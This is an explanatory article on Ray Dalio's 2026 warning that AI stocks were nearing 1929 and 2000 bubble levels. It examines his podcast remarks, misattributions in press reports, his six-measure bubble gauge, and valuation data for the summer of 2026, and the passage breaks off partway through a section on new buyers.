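# Ray Dalio's 2026 warning that AI stocks were nearing the bubble levels of 1929 and 2000

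## What Dalio said on the podcast and how it was reported

Ray Dalio is an American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund (a private fund for institutions and wealthy clients that may borrow or bet on falling prices). In the summer of 2026 he warned that shares in artificial intelligence companies showed the classic signs of a bubble, by which he means a price too high to last. He compared the boom with the one in American shares in the 1920s, which ended in the crash of 1929 and the Great Depression, and with the American internet or "dot-com" boom, which collapsed in 2000. Most readers learned of the warning from news reports about a single long interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, which its host, Steven Bartlett, released on 30 July 2026.

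### Dalio and Bridgewater

Dalio started Bridgewater in 1975 in a two-bedroom apartment and, according to the firm's *Our Founder*, built it up over 47 years, serving at various times as chief executive, chief investment officer and chairman. He calls himself a global macro investor, one who bets more on the direction of economies, interest rates and currencies than on single companies. His reputation for forecasting crashes comes mainly from 2008. Bartlett reminded listeners that Bridgewater made 9.5% that year while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by nearly 40%. Dalio said the firm had made its investors around $53 billion in total, with an average return of about 12%.

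Dalio no longer runs Bridgewater, owns any of it or sits on its board. He stepped down as chief executive in 2017 and handed all his voting rights to the board on 30 September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). Fortune reported that he also stepped down as co-chief investment officer that day, but Bridgewater's own page dates this to 2020. In July 2025 the firm, which then managed $92.1 billion, told its investors that it had bought back his last shares, according to Hedgeweek. He also left the board, and Brunei's sovereign wealth fund separately took a stake of nearly 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm* (2025). Since then he has run the investments of his family office, the private company that manages his fortune, as he confirmed in Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Embraces Family Office Life as CIO* (2025). Most of the coverage accurately calls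 him the "Bridgewater founder", but the opinions he gave in 2026 were his own and not the firm's.

Following the interview requires some financial vocabulary. A share is a part of a company's ownership, with a claim on its profits. A company's valuation is the total value implied by the price of its latest share sale or trade, so an investor who pays $50 million for a twentieth of a company values it at $1 billion. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Leverage means buying with borrowed money, or through products that multiply gains and losses. For example, someone who buys a $100 share with $50 of savings and a $50 loan loses a fifth of the savings when the share falls by a tenth. Interest is the charge for borrowing money, and when interest rates rise, it goes up on new loans and many old ones.

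### The conversation

According to the chapter list in the official episode description, The Diary Of CEO's *Ray Dalio* (2026), the discussion of bubbles runs from 2:35 to 16:45, about 14 minutes of a 90-minute programme. The rest covers savings, jobs, taxes, the decline of Britain and the rivalry of great powers. The day after the release, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published 董 (Dong Jing)'s report *达利欧重大判断* ("Dalio's major judgement"), with a partial transcript in an AI-assisted translation that records the opening in detail. The transcript is a good guide to who spoke and in what order, but the English-language reports are safer for Dalio's exact words.

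Bartlett began by playing a clip of an earlier guest, Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO. In the clip, Grantham says that the peak will probably come soon, that all the signs fit, and that this is the biggest investment bubble in American history. The Miami Herald had reported in June on Grantham's appearance on the show.

"He's right," Dalio answered, but he immediately added that he did not want to rush to a conclusion and preferred to explain the reasoning first. The reports mostly left this out, though it affects how much he was agreeing to. Grantham had made claims about the bubble's timing and size as well as its existence. In his explanation, Dalio did not say when the boom would end or rank it against earlier ones. Eight weeks before, he had told Bloomberg that the market was close to the levels of 1929 and 2000 but not at them, which is hard to reconcile with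 "the biggest in American history". The safest reading is that he agreed there was a bubble.

In Dalio's account, a bubble starts with a technology that deserves the excitement. In the 1920s, he said, homes first got electricity, refrigerators and indoor lighting, while cars, aeroplanes and radio were spreading. Everyone expected these things to be great, and they were. But Benzinga's *Ray Dalio Warns AI Bubble Could Burst Like 1929, 2000* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who fall for a technology "lose sight that the price of it matters". They bid shares up, some of them with borrowed money, until profits cannot keep pace with prices.

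When share prices rise, investors who own shares have more collateral (property a lender can take if the loan goes bad). They can then borrow more and buy more shares, which pushes prices up further. Dalio said a change in tax policy, a rise in interest rates or debts falling due can force owners to find cash. Wealth is not money, he said, and people have to sell it before they can spend it. When enough owners sell, they prick the bubble, to use his word. Prices fall and collateral shrinks, but loans still need repaying, so owners sell more. People who have lost money also stop going to restaurants, so the losses spread to people who never owned shares. He said a recession usually follows, and gave the Great Depression as an example.

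Bartlett then restated the idea using an imaginary AI share that falls from $100 to $25 after its owner has borrowed against it, and Dalio agreed. Dalio gave his own example of how easily companies create paper wealth. A company can raise $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, which makes its founder a billionaire even though nobody has paid $1 billion for the company.

Asked whether he saw signs of a bubble now, Dalio said yes three times and called them "classic signs". He added that a bubble is "a degree thing", so the useful question is how much of one there is. He pointed to the behaviour of buyers, particularly inexperienced people making leveraged bets on the stock market. Some use leveraged exchange-traded funds, which trade like ordinary shares but multiply the daily moves of an index, commonly by two or three. "It's more like they're crapshooting," he said. He gave no figures for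 this behaviour in the quoted passages.

Despite his warning, Dalio advised listeners against trying to time the market. *达利欧最新访谈* (2026), a report by the financial publisher Gelonghui on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises him as saying that even professionals struggle to predict when a bubble will burst, and that ordinary people often lose by trying to buy low and sell high. The advice follows from his view that high prices alone do not burst a bubble; somebody has to need cash. In June he had said that timing the market requires both understanding the bubble and watching for it to be pricked, as quoted in Livewire's *Ray Dalio's warning to investors*.

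Dalio told Bartlett that people are right to be excited about AI because it will change almost everything. He described it as a successor to the tractor, since machines took over physical work and AI is taking over some thinking and reasoning. He expected the gains to go to few people, mainly company owners and the small group, perhaps up to a tenth of the population, who learn to use AI at the frontier. In June he had explained in Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026) why sound technologies so regularly produce bad investments. He argued that a company in a technological race must either spend heavily without worrying whether it is too much, or spend too little and lose market share, and that nobody gets the amount exactly right. On that view, competition leads even sensible managers to overspend, and an investor can be right about AI and still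 lose money on the shares. Dalio maintained both views in September when, according to Pringle's *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (2026), he called AI one of the biggest productivity-enhancing forces and also "a bubble that is going to have devastating effects on many people".

### The Big Cycle, cash and gold

Dalio places the AI boom within what he calls the Big Cycle, a pattern of rise and decline in leading countries that lasts 80 years on average. The present cycle began in 1945, and he thinks the United States and Britain are in its declining phase. The official episode description lists five forces behind the cycle, while Dong's report focuses on three. Governments have run up debts and cannot pay for what they have promised. The gap between rich and poor has widened, so that in a downturn left and right end up, as he put it, "at each other's throats". And American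 power abroad is fading, which he compared with Britain's position in the Suez crisis of 1956. As evidence of the domestic conflict, he cited Britain's six prime ministers in seven years. The theory is very hard to test, because modern history contains only a handful of 80-year cycles and it is easy to choose different starting dates for them. His argument about AI shares does not depend on the theory, but the theory gives a reason to expect that a crash now would do more political damage than the one in 2000 did.

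Dalio advised people to diversify by spreading their savings across assets that do not all fall together. Tokens on the table between the two men represented shares, cash, gold, bonds, property and bitcoin. He was most critical of cash, which people keep in the bank because it feels safest. He called it the worst investment over long periods because inflation erodes its value. He assumed inflation of 3.5% to 4% and interest at about the same rate, and pointed out that the interest is taxed. If both rates are 4%, a saver who pays a quarter of the interest in tax loses roughly 1% of purchasing power a year.

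Dalio said an ordinary portfolio should hold 5% to 15% in hard money, meaning money that no government can print. He prefers gold bars to bitcoin for this, though he keeps about 1% in bitcoin himself. Gold tends to do well when shares and bonds do badly, he said, and central banks hold it as a reserve. He doubted that they would ever hold much bitcoin, which governments can monitor and tax, and he also raised quantum computing as a threat to it. He cited Russia as well, where other governments seized the country's foreign assets but, by his account, could not reach its gold.

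Dalio's description of cash as the "worst investment" is in some tension with his account of how bubbles burst, in which people who need cash and have only assets to sell suffer most, while those who hold cash do well. The two are consistent if he was describing cash over decades and forced selling over a few bad months. But a listener who held no cash because of the remark would risk having to sell assets when the bubble burst.

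### The press reports

The reports conveyed the substance of the interview, but their details were careless. Dong's article merged two answers, presenting "He's right" and the remark about classic signs as one continuous reply to Grantham's clip. In the transcript attached to the article, "He's right" leads into Dalio's reluctance to rush to a conclusion. Dong also wrote of a "textbook" AI bubble, which is slightly stronger than Dalio's phrase, since a market can show signs of a bubble without being a textbook case. Gelonghui's report on Phoenix went further and put a whole sentence in quotation marks, to the effect that the AI revolution is real but investors are making a new bubble. That sentence is a fair summary of Dalio's view, but it does not appear in Wallstreetcn's partial transcript.

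The main English-language report was Lichtenberg (2026), *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, published by the business magazine Fortune on 4 August. It credits Dalio with the thought experiment about the $100 share, but the transcript attributes it to Bartlett, the podcast's host. The wording supports the transcript, because the speaker says "like you said" about a point Dalio had made minutes earlier. The error does little harm to the argument, which is Dalio's own, but the round numbers were Bartlett's. Readers who believe Dalio chose them could take the fall from $100 to $25, a loss of 75%, as his estimate of how far AI shares might drop.

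The same article contains a second, more important misattribution. Lichtenberg writes that a friend who runs an AI company told Dalio he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn and meant to buy up struggling competitors when it came. The friend was Bartlett's, and Dalio heard the story from Bartlett at the same moment as the audience. The error makes the story sound like private information that a company head had confided to Dalio. The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, also attributed the story to Dalio, in the same words as Fortune.

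Lichtenberg also added useful context to the quotations, including Grantham's forecasting record, the stock market debut of the rocket company SpaceX, and the views of strategists at Goldman Sachs and elsewhere. This material is Fortune's reporting, not evidence that Dalio gave Bartlett.

The most widely repeated part of the article was its headline, which claimed that the AI bubble was "nearing 1929, 2000 levels". In the first 50 minutes of the episode, which include both chapters on bubbles, Dalio names those years as examples of bubbles but doesn't say how close the present market is to either. Benzinga's headline two weeks later, that the bubble "could burst like 1929, 2000", is closer to what he told Bartlett. The claim about levels matches his Bloomberg Television interview of 3 June, in which he cited his own bubble indicators and said the market was "close to—not at" the levels of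 those years. *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had also covered that interview, and Lichtenberg probably carried the phrase over from that article to the one about the podcast.

So "nearing" fairly describes Dalio's view in 2026, but it was attributed to the wrong interview. Other reports dropped the qualification. The Star-Telegram's *Ray Dalio says investors face valuation worries fueled by AI boom* turned the June remark into a claim that American shares "are at" the bubble levels of 1929 and 2000, which he had been careful to deny. He had seen a wider gap the previous November, when he put the AI bubble at "about 80%" of the euphoria before those crashes, according to Fortune (2026).

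At a Forbes conference in Singapore in October, according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), Dalio placed the market just before the point at which rising interest rates burst the bubble, and said, "I think we are close to that." In June he had used "close" to describe how high prices were. Now he was forecasting when they would fall, the kind of forecast he had advised Bartlett's listeners not to act on.

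## How Dalio defines a bubble and measures it

Dalio told Bartlett that a bubble is "a degree thing", and he has measured bubbles that way for more than a decade. His bubble gauge, which he also calls a bubble indicator, combines six measures of a market into one reading that he can compare with readings from the past century. He described it in February 2021 in Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, where he defined a bubble as "an unsustainably high price".

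### What counts as a bubble

The everyday meaning is slightly different. In Entrepreneur's *Ray Dalio Says We're in an AI Bubble*, a report on his views in November 2025, a bubble means prices far above what the underlying businesses are worth. Economists make that idea exact with present value, which is what all of a share's future payments are worth today. A payment that arrives later is worth less, because money in hand could earn a return in the meantime. If a share will pay C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, and investors require a return of r a year, its present value is

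C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

By this definition, a share that costs much more than its present value is in a bubble. But nobody knows the future payments. If they grow at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to C₁/(r − g). Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors require a return of 7% a year. The share is worth $100 if the payments grow by 2% a year, and about $167 if they grow by 4%. A price of $150 would therefore be well above the share's value at 2% growth but below it at 4%.

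Dalio's word "unsustainably" emphasizes whether the conditions supporting a price can last. Those conditions include who owns the shares and how they paid for them, as well as future profits. In Asianet Newsable's *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We're 80% Into A Full-Blown 'AI Bubble'* (2025), he contrasts "strong hands", who invest their own money for the long term, with "weak hands", who have borrowed and are more likely to sell under pressure. Two companies with the same price and prospects can have different mixes of these shareholders, which a present-value calculation would not show.

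He has not been entirely consistent about the role of profits. In a November 2025 essay, translated in full in Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025), he describes a bubble as financial wealth that has grown very large relative to the amount of money, mainly because people buy assets on credit. He says that people who look for a bubble by asking whether a company will eventually earn enough to justify its price do not understand how bubbles work. Yet two of his six measures assess something very close to that. Part of the conflict goes away if prices show how far a market could fall while the need for cash determines when it falls. The Wealth Advisor quotes, in the original English, a sentence from the essay that supports this reading because it concerns only why bubbles burst. But the essay also objects to using future profits to identify bubbles, so it still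 conflicts with his gauge.

Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, objects to the idea of a bubble. His theory of efficient markets holds that prices already reflect the available information about future values. Cochrane (2013) explains in *Eugene Fama* that traders who see a sign that a share will be worth more compete to buy it until the price includes the news, so nobody should be able to predict where the price goes next. Anyone who calls a market a bubble is claiming to predict a fall, and Fama wants proof that they can. Fight Finance's *Asset Bubbles* reports that in 2010 he called most bubbles "twenty-twenty hindsight", because after any fall one can find somebody who had said that prices were too high. In his Nobel lecture slides, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2018) puts "Bubbles" in quotation marks, directly after tests of whether returns can be predicted.

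Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama, had warned of both the dot-com and housing bubbles. Fama told public radio that he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten, according to WNIN (2013). Shiller joked that he probably could, if he lived long enough. Extreme bubbles are too rare for any forecaster to build the record Fama asks for. Dalio's own gauge identifies only two in American shares in more than a century.

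Dalio concedes part of Fama's argument. He wrote in 2021 that the gauge was not perfectly accurate and that using it to time the top of a market was "precarious". He claimed only that it predicted fairly well which shares would do better than others over the next three to five years. In November 2025 he went further and told CNBC that markets "in that territory" return very little over the following ten years (Pringle, 2025, *'Don't sell just because there's a bubble,' says Ray Dalio*). Even if he is right, low returns would not settle the argument with Fama, because investors who feel safe may knowingly accept them. High prices would then come before poor returns without anyone having made a mistake.

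*Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) describes a bubble as enthusiasm that starts with news of rising prices and spreads from person to person by "psychological contagion". Dalio's measures of new buyers and of mood cover this. Grantham's firm, GMO, uses a purely statistical test. Its *Let The Wild Rumpus Begin* (2022) defines a bubble as a price at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend, and a "superbubble" as one at least three above. A standard deviation measures how far prices usually stray from the trend. If those deviations followed a bell curve, prices would be at least two standard deviations above the trend about one year in 44. The test ignores borrowing and mood, but anyone with a long series of prices can repeat it, given an agreed way to draw the trend.

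### The six measures

Dalio's first measure compares prices with traditional yardsticks. The best known is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. Interactive Investor's *What Ray Dalio's 'bubble indicator' says about the Magnificent Seven* also mentions book value, which is what a company owns minus what it owes. In later versions Dalio also gives present value as an example. In *Are We in a Stock Market Bubble?*, Dalio (2024) acknowledges that his view of the price of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) relied partly on analysts' forecasts of growth, including growth from AI. This is a weakness in a boom, because if analysts share the general excitement, their forecasts rise along with prices and the shares look reasonably priced.

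The second measure tests whether share prices are based on conditions that cannot last. Bridgewater calculates how fast profits must grow for shares to return more than bonds, which are tradable loans to governments or companies. Suppose bonds yield 5% and a $100 share pays $2 a year. The payment provides 2%, so it must grow by more than 3% a year for the share to beat the bond. If the share price doubles to $200, the payment provides only 1% and must grow by more than 4% a year. The same growth is required if the price stays at $100 but bonds yield 6%, so the reading can rise without any change in share prices. Bond yields had the opposite effect in February 2021, when Dalio wrote that shares were expensive in absolute terms but not extremely so next to bonds.

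The third measure is a rush of new buyers. Dalio considers it a warning because these buyers tend to be unsophisticated and to buy because prices have already risen. The fourth is sentiment. When nearly everyone is optimistic, most people who want shares already own them, so few buyers remain and many owners could sell. Bridgewater measures sentiment with investor surveys. It also looks at IPOs, because companies like to sell shares when the public is eager. IPOs were the "hottest since the 2000 bubble" in early 2021 and had almost stopped by early 2024.

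The fifth measure is leverage, which matters because people who have borrowed may have to sell when prices fall. The 2021 version counted options as well as loans. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it usually costs a small fraction of the share's price, so a modest rise in the share can multiply the owner's money and a fall can wipe it out.

The sixth measure covers "extended forward purchases", which are things people buy well before they need them, to profit from rising prices or protect themselves against them. The clearest examples are in commodities and property, where a builder might stockpile copper or a speculator might sign for unbuilt flats. For shares, Bridgewater looks mainly at takeovers and capital spending, which is the money companies put into long-lived assets such as factories and data centres. Heavy spending suggests that managers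 expect strong demand to continue. The measure is directly relevant to AI, but it does not show whether a company has judged future demand correctly or overbuilt.

### From single shares to one reading

For each share, Bridgewater combines several statistics into a gauge for each of the six measures, then combines those gauges into an index for the share. It uses these indexes to produce a reading for the whole market. Dalio has published the questions, the results and some charts, but not the full list of statistics or their weights. He says the exact construction is proprietary.

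Dalio measures individual shares, so he can find a bubble in one part of a market that looks ordinary overall. In February 2021 the gauge showed about 5% of the 1,000 largest American companies in a bubble, roughly half the proportion at the height of the dot-com boom. According to Institutional Investor, none of the six measures was in bubble territory for the market as a whole, but new buyers, sentiment and leverage were for emerging technology companies. Three years later, forward purchases were low across the market even though the Magnificent Seven's capital spending was at a record relative to both their sales and the economy.

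The headline readings therefore describe American shares in general, so a high reading does not show that AI shares in particular, or non-AI shares, are in a bubble. Newspapers that reported Dalio's remarks as a measurement of "the AI bubble" blurred this distinction, though he often switches between AI shares and the wider market himself.

### The readings from 2021 to 2026

Most of the published readings are percentiles. A reading at the 77th percentile is higher than 77% of past readings. A dash in the table means that Dalio gave no separate reading with that statement or did not put one in words.

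| Date | Overall | Price | Required growth | New buyers | Sentiment | Leverage | Forward purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 and 2000 peaks | 100 | above 82 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| February 2021 | 77 | 82 | 77 | 95 | 85 | just under 80 | lowest of the six |
| January 2022 | "70% of the way" to the peaks | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| May 2022 | 40 | 50 | 60 | near pre-pandemic average | significantly negative | 50 | 40 |
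| February 2024 | 52 | 73 | 67 | 55 | neutral to slightly positive | 23 | 38 |
| November 2025 | about 80% of the peaks | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | "early stages of a bubble" (AI boom) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | close to, but not at, the peaks | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The 2022 figures come from Dalio's *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks* (2022), which Nordot published with its component readings. The 2024 update appeared on LinkedIn on 29 February, according to a blog post from that week.

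The published numbers only partly fit a plain average of the six measures. If the overall reading were calculated that way, forward purchases would have been at about 44 in February 2021, which fits Dalio's description of them as the weakest measure. Sentiment would have been at 56 in February 2024, which fits "neutral to slightly positive". May 2022 is harder to explain, because the readings for new buyers and sentiment would have to total only 40, and Dalio wrote that new buying was back around its level before the pandemic. The weights may be unequal, or going from single shares to the whole market may change the result.

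In the gauge's February 2024 reading, early in the AI boom, Dalio called the Magnificent Seven only "a bit frothy", although they had gained more than 80% in value since January 2023 and made up over a quarter of the S&P 500. He compared Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with Cisco, a network equipment maker that was a favourite of the dot-com years. Nvidia's price was about 27 times the profit that analysts expected two years ahead, while Cisco's had reached 100 times. Nvidia's value had risen about tenfold, but its profits had also grown quickly, and it had orders that Bridgewater could verify. Dalio was less confident about these stocks than about the market as a whole, because he did not know how much difference generative AI would make.

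By late 2025 his assessment had changed. In October he told CNBC that the indicator was relatively high and compared the market with 1998–99 and 1927–28, a year or two before the crashes (investingLive, *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and 'ticking time bomb' U.S. deficit*). On 20 November he gave CNBC the 80% figure and said there was "definitely a bubble in markets" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns*). In December he saw a bubble "by almost all of those measures" and said it was quite similar to 2000 but not at the level of 1929 (The Daily Hodl, 2025).

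A few weeks later he wrote on X that the AI boom was "now in the early stages of a bubble", as quoted in *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'* (Bove, 2026). It is odd to call something 80% of the way to a historic peak in November and in its early stages in January. He may have meant that the AI boom was younger than the wider rise in shares, or that it had a long way to run before anything pricked it. Either way, the phrase is too vague to treat as a reading of the gauge.

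Dalio made the June comparison with 1929 and 2000 in an interview with Dani Burger of Bloomberg at the Forbes Iconoclast Summit in New York. AI came up only after more than eight minutes of the 13-minute conversation, according to the chapter list in *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio* (2026), a partial transcript. Most of the earlier discussion was about American government debt, which Dalio said was past the point of no return, with the government spending $7 trillion a year and taking in $5 trillion.

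Dalio gave no number for how close the bubble reading was to those peaks, but he described it as "rising", according to Lichtenberg. One possible reason, which he had mentioned earlier in the interview, is that bonds had fallen in price while shares had risen, so expected returns on shares were now low relative to those on bonds. His second measure compares these returns. He also warned that China could crash every AI share by blockading Taiwan and stopping its chip exports for a week, a danger that none of the six measures would register.

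### Is 80% of the peak the same as the 80th percentile?

A percentile is the share of past readings that were lower, whereas a percentage of the peak is today's reading divided by the highest past one. If 98 of a hundred past readings were below 60 and the other two were 100, a new reading of 80 would be 80% of the peak but higher than 98% of past readings. A reading at the 77th percentile of the same record might be as low as 45.

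A 77th percentile reading is not very rare. If Bridgewater ranked the February 2021 reading against its whole chart, which started in 1910, about 25 years' worth of readings were higher. ForexLive's *Dalio gauge shows equity markets frothy but not in a bubble* reported that the market had passed the same level at least 14 times since 1920. If the 80% reading in November 2025 was a percentage of the peak rather than a percentile, it could have been far more unusual than the 2021 reading.

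Dalio's "about 80%" was most likely a percentile, loosely described, because he seems to use percentages and percentiles interchangeably. In the 2022 update, he describes January's reading as 70% of the way to the highest bubble and May's as the 40th percentile, and treats them as two points on one scale. He also gives the peaks of the 1920s and 1990s as "100%", where the 2021 post had said the 100th percentile.

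In that case the gauge had risen only about three points since February 2021. When it read 77, he said that some shares were in extreme bubbles and others were not. At about 80, he said there was definitely a bubble in markets. A reading of 70 had put the market "at the edge of a bubble" in January 2022. He has never published a threshold at which a market becomes a bubble. This is reasonable for somebody who thinks in degrees, but it leaves him free to describe similar readings in stronger or weaker terms.

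Percentiles also cannot exceed 100, even for a market more extreme than those of 1929 and 2000. The scale therefore cannot show which of those bubbles was larger or confirm Grantham's claim that the present bubble is the biggest in American history.

### What outsiders cannot check

The November figure may not have come from the same gauge. Asianet Newsable reports that the indicator behind it uses leverage, the money supply and the concentration of wealth, with data going back to 1900. Lichtenberg's account of the June interview lists sentiment, concentration and valuation. Neither list matches the six measures, which do not include concentration or the money supply. Journalists may have shortened a long explanation. But the earlier readings came from Bridgewater's research, and Dalio had left the firm by the summer of 2025, so he may since have built a different indicator or changed the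 old one.

The November essay contains another possible source of the 80% figure, the value of shares relative to the amount of money. It cannot be the only source, because that ratio was at its highest level in at least 120 years, according to Business Today (2025), and so was already above its 1929 and 2000 levels.

Dalio's comparison with 1929 also has weaker data behind it than his comparison with 2000. In both 2022 and 2024, he admitted that his data on new buyers, and on some of the measures listed after it, did not go back to the 1920s. He relied on "accounts of the time" to say that new buyers had flooded in. The reading of 100 for 1929 must therefore rest on fewer measures than the reading for 2000, or on estimates for the missing ones. He has clearly cited 1929 levels for only two measures, price and required growth.

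The inputs may also have changed over time. In 2021 and 2022, Dalio said the leverage measure treated options as a form of borrowing. In 2024 he left that out and discussed options under sentiment, and the leverage reading was 23, down from 50 two years earlier. He pointed to a decline in household borrowing to buy shares, which was near a ten-year low, so the drop probably wasn't due only to a change in definition, though nobody outside the firm can tell how much of it was.

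Public and commercial sources provide many of the inputs, including share prices, company profits, bond yields, loans to investors, IPOs and capital spending, so an independent analyst can apply the six questions to AI shares without knowing how Bridgewater weighs the answers.

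## Dalio's six measures applied to AI stocks in summer 2026

Dalio gave no separate readings for his six measures in his public statements in 2026, so the figures below, for June to August, are an outsider's reconstruction from public data. The most obvious comparison is with February 2024, when Dalio applied the measures to the Magnificent Seven and judged those companies "a bit frothy but not in a full-on bubble".

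Many of the available figures cover the whole American market, because the longest price records follow broad indexes and regulators publish investors' borrowing as a single total. These figures still help in assessing AI stocks, because AI companies make up a large part of the market. Their share of its total value rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks.

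### Prices

The usual long-run measure of stock valuation is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE. It divides the price of an index by the average of ten years of inflation-adjusted profits, so that one very good or bad year does not distort the result.

| Month | CAPE of the S&P 500 and its predecessors |
|---|---|
| October 1929 | 32.6 |
| December 1999 (record) | 44.2 |
| March 2024 | 33.8 |
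| May 2026 | 41.4 |
| June 2026 | 39.5 |
| July 2026 | 40.9 |

The figures for October 1929 and May 2026 come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *150 Years of Market History Predicts Trump's Bull Market Is Almost Over* (2026), and those for December 1999 and June 2026 come from Advisor Perspectives (2026). The March 2024 figure comes from YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller CAPE Ratio*, and the July 2026 figure comes from The Motley Fool's *As 26-Year Stock Market Milestone Approaches, History Points to What Comes Next* (2026). These publishers may use prices from slightly different times or slightly different estimates of recent profits, so the dip in June may not reflect a real change in valuation.

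The CAPE for American shares was much higher in the summer of 2026 than in October 1929, and 7% to 11% below its record. Advisor Perspectives put June's ratio at about the 99th percentile of its history. But the CAPE had passed its October 1929 level by March 2024, weeks after Dalio put his own price measure at the 73rd percentile and saw no bubble. A CAPE above its 1929 level is evidently not enough for his gauge to show a bubble.

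The S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the price by the profits analysts expect over the next 12 months, looked ordinary. It was 20.0 on 7 August, compared with an average of 19.9 over the previous five years and 19.0 over the previous ten, according to *Earnings Insight*, a regular report from the data company FactSet (Butters, 2026). On the day after the podcast's release, it was 19.6 (FactSet, 2026).

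The two ratios pointed to different conclusions because profits had risen so fast. The S&P 500 closed at about 7,710 before the August report. At 20 times expected profits, that price implies profits of about $385 per unit of the index over the next year. At a CAPE of about 41, it implies average profits of about $190 over the past decade. Analysts were therefore forecasting profits about twice the ten-year average, even after adjusting that average for inflation. The valuation was fairly normal if the forecasts were right, but close to the 1999 record if profits returned to their average.

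No forward ratio exists for 1929 because nobody then compiled analysts' forecasts for the whole market. For the dot-com years, the best comparison in Dalio's own work is Cisco, which traded at 100 times the profits expected two years ahead. The big AI companies of 2026 were far below that as a group. The most expensive sectors in August, by forward ratio, were industrial companies at 25.2 and consumer discretionary companies, which include Amazon and Tesla, at 24.3. The technology sector (Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple) and the communication sector (Alphabet and Meta) must therefore both have been below 24.3. The BIS had found technology valuations still well below the dot-com peak in late 2025. By March 2026 the valuations of the Magnificent Seven had fallen, while American shares in general stayed expensive, according to BIS (2026).

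In 2024 Dalio called the seven fairly priced as a group, with Alphabet and Meta somewhat cheap and Tesla somewhat expensive. They do not seem to have become much more expensive relative to forecasts since then. The ratios leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known companies that do little except AI, because their shares did not yet trade publicly. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of close to $1 trillion.

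### The profits that prices assumed

Dalio's second measure is how fast profits must grow for shares to beat bonds. A rough estimate for August 2026 assumes that companies pay half their profits to shareholders, through dividends or share buybacks, and that bonds yield 4.5%. Half of the index's $385 in profits is about $193, or 2.5% of the index price. For shares to beat bonds, these payments would have to grow by more than 2% a year indefinitely, which is modest because that growth includes inflation.

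If profits first dropped back to their ten-year average of $190, half of that would be $95, or 1.2% of the price, and payments would have to grow by more than 3.3% a year from a base half as high. Growth of 3.3% is still unremarkable. It is harder to believe that the profits of 2026 were a new normal level from which to grow. When Dalio described this measure in 2024, his example of unsustainable conditions was people projecting past growth forward late in a cycle, when capacity limits mean that it cannot continue.

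There were several reasons to doubt the level. With most results in, Butters reported that S&P 500 profits in the second quarter were 50.4% higher than a year earlier. Part of those profits came from investment gains rather than sales. Alphabet's profits included a $98 billion gain, mostly from increases in the value of shares it had not sold. Amazon's included $53.4 billion, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Both companies reported about three times the profit per share that analysts had expected. Without the two companies, the index's profit growth falls to 32.0%.

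The effect was larger still for the Magnificent Seven, whose combined profits rose by 118.5%, or by 43.2% without Alphabet and Amazon, according to Butters at the end of August. This makes it harder to use price-earnings ratios to look for a bubble, because when investors value Anthropic more highly, Amazon's profits rise and its shares look cheaper relative to those profits. If AI valuations fell, the same accounting would produce losses.

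Another doubt is whether chipmakers' profits will last. Semiconductor companies' profits rose 135% on 77% more revenue, and without them the technology sector's profit growth would have been 34.3% instead of 70.4%. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the volume of AI-related exports had grown, but that a large part of the increase in their value came from higher prices. Chipmakers can charge such prices during a shortage, but the new factories they build eventually end it. Oil companies' profits also rose that quarter, by 147%, because oil cost 45% more than a year earlier. This had little to do with AI, but it made the whole index look cheaper relative to profits.

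Profits could fall if margins return to their recent average. S&P 500 companies kept 16.9% of their revenue as profit, the most since FactSet's records began in 2009. Without Alphabet and Amazon, the figure was 15.0%. The five-year average was 12.4%. If forecasts for the next year assume a margin of 15% and companies earn 12.4% on the same sales, profits would be 17% lower than forecast, and the forward price-to-earnings ratio of 20 would be 24 when calculated with those lower profits.

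Some Wall Street strategists had reached a similar view by August. Lichtenberg reported that Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs saw no valuation bubble in technology but thought there might be "an earnings bubble", and that Peter Berezin of BCA Research had argued the same for months. Berezin compared AI with other boom-and-bust industries, such as banks before 2008, whose shares looked cheap because their profits were temporarily high.

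In 2024 Dalio found the Magnificent Seven "frothy" but not in a bubble on this measure, partly because their value had grown roughly in line with their profits. That argument still held in 2026, when their profits were growing even faster, but it depends on the quality of those profits. Analysts raised their estimate of 2026 profits per unit of the index from $340.49 at the end of June to $361.38 at the end of August (Butters, 2026). The one-off gains at Alphabet and Amazon probably account for a good part of the increase.

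### New buyers and the market's mood

Dalio considers new buyers most dangerous when they are "weak hands" who have borrowed to buy. Suppose two equally well-informed people each own $10,000 of AI shares, but one paid from savings and the other borrowed half the money. After a 40% fall, the first has $6,000 and can wait for years. The second has $1,000 left after the debt, and the broker will already have demanded more cash or sold the shares.

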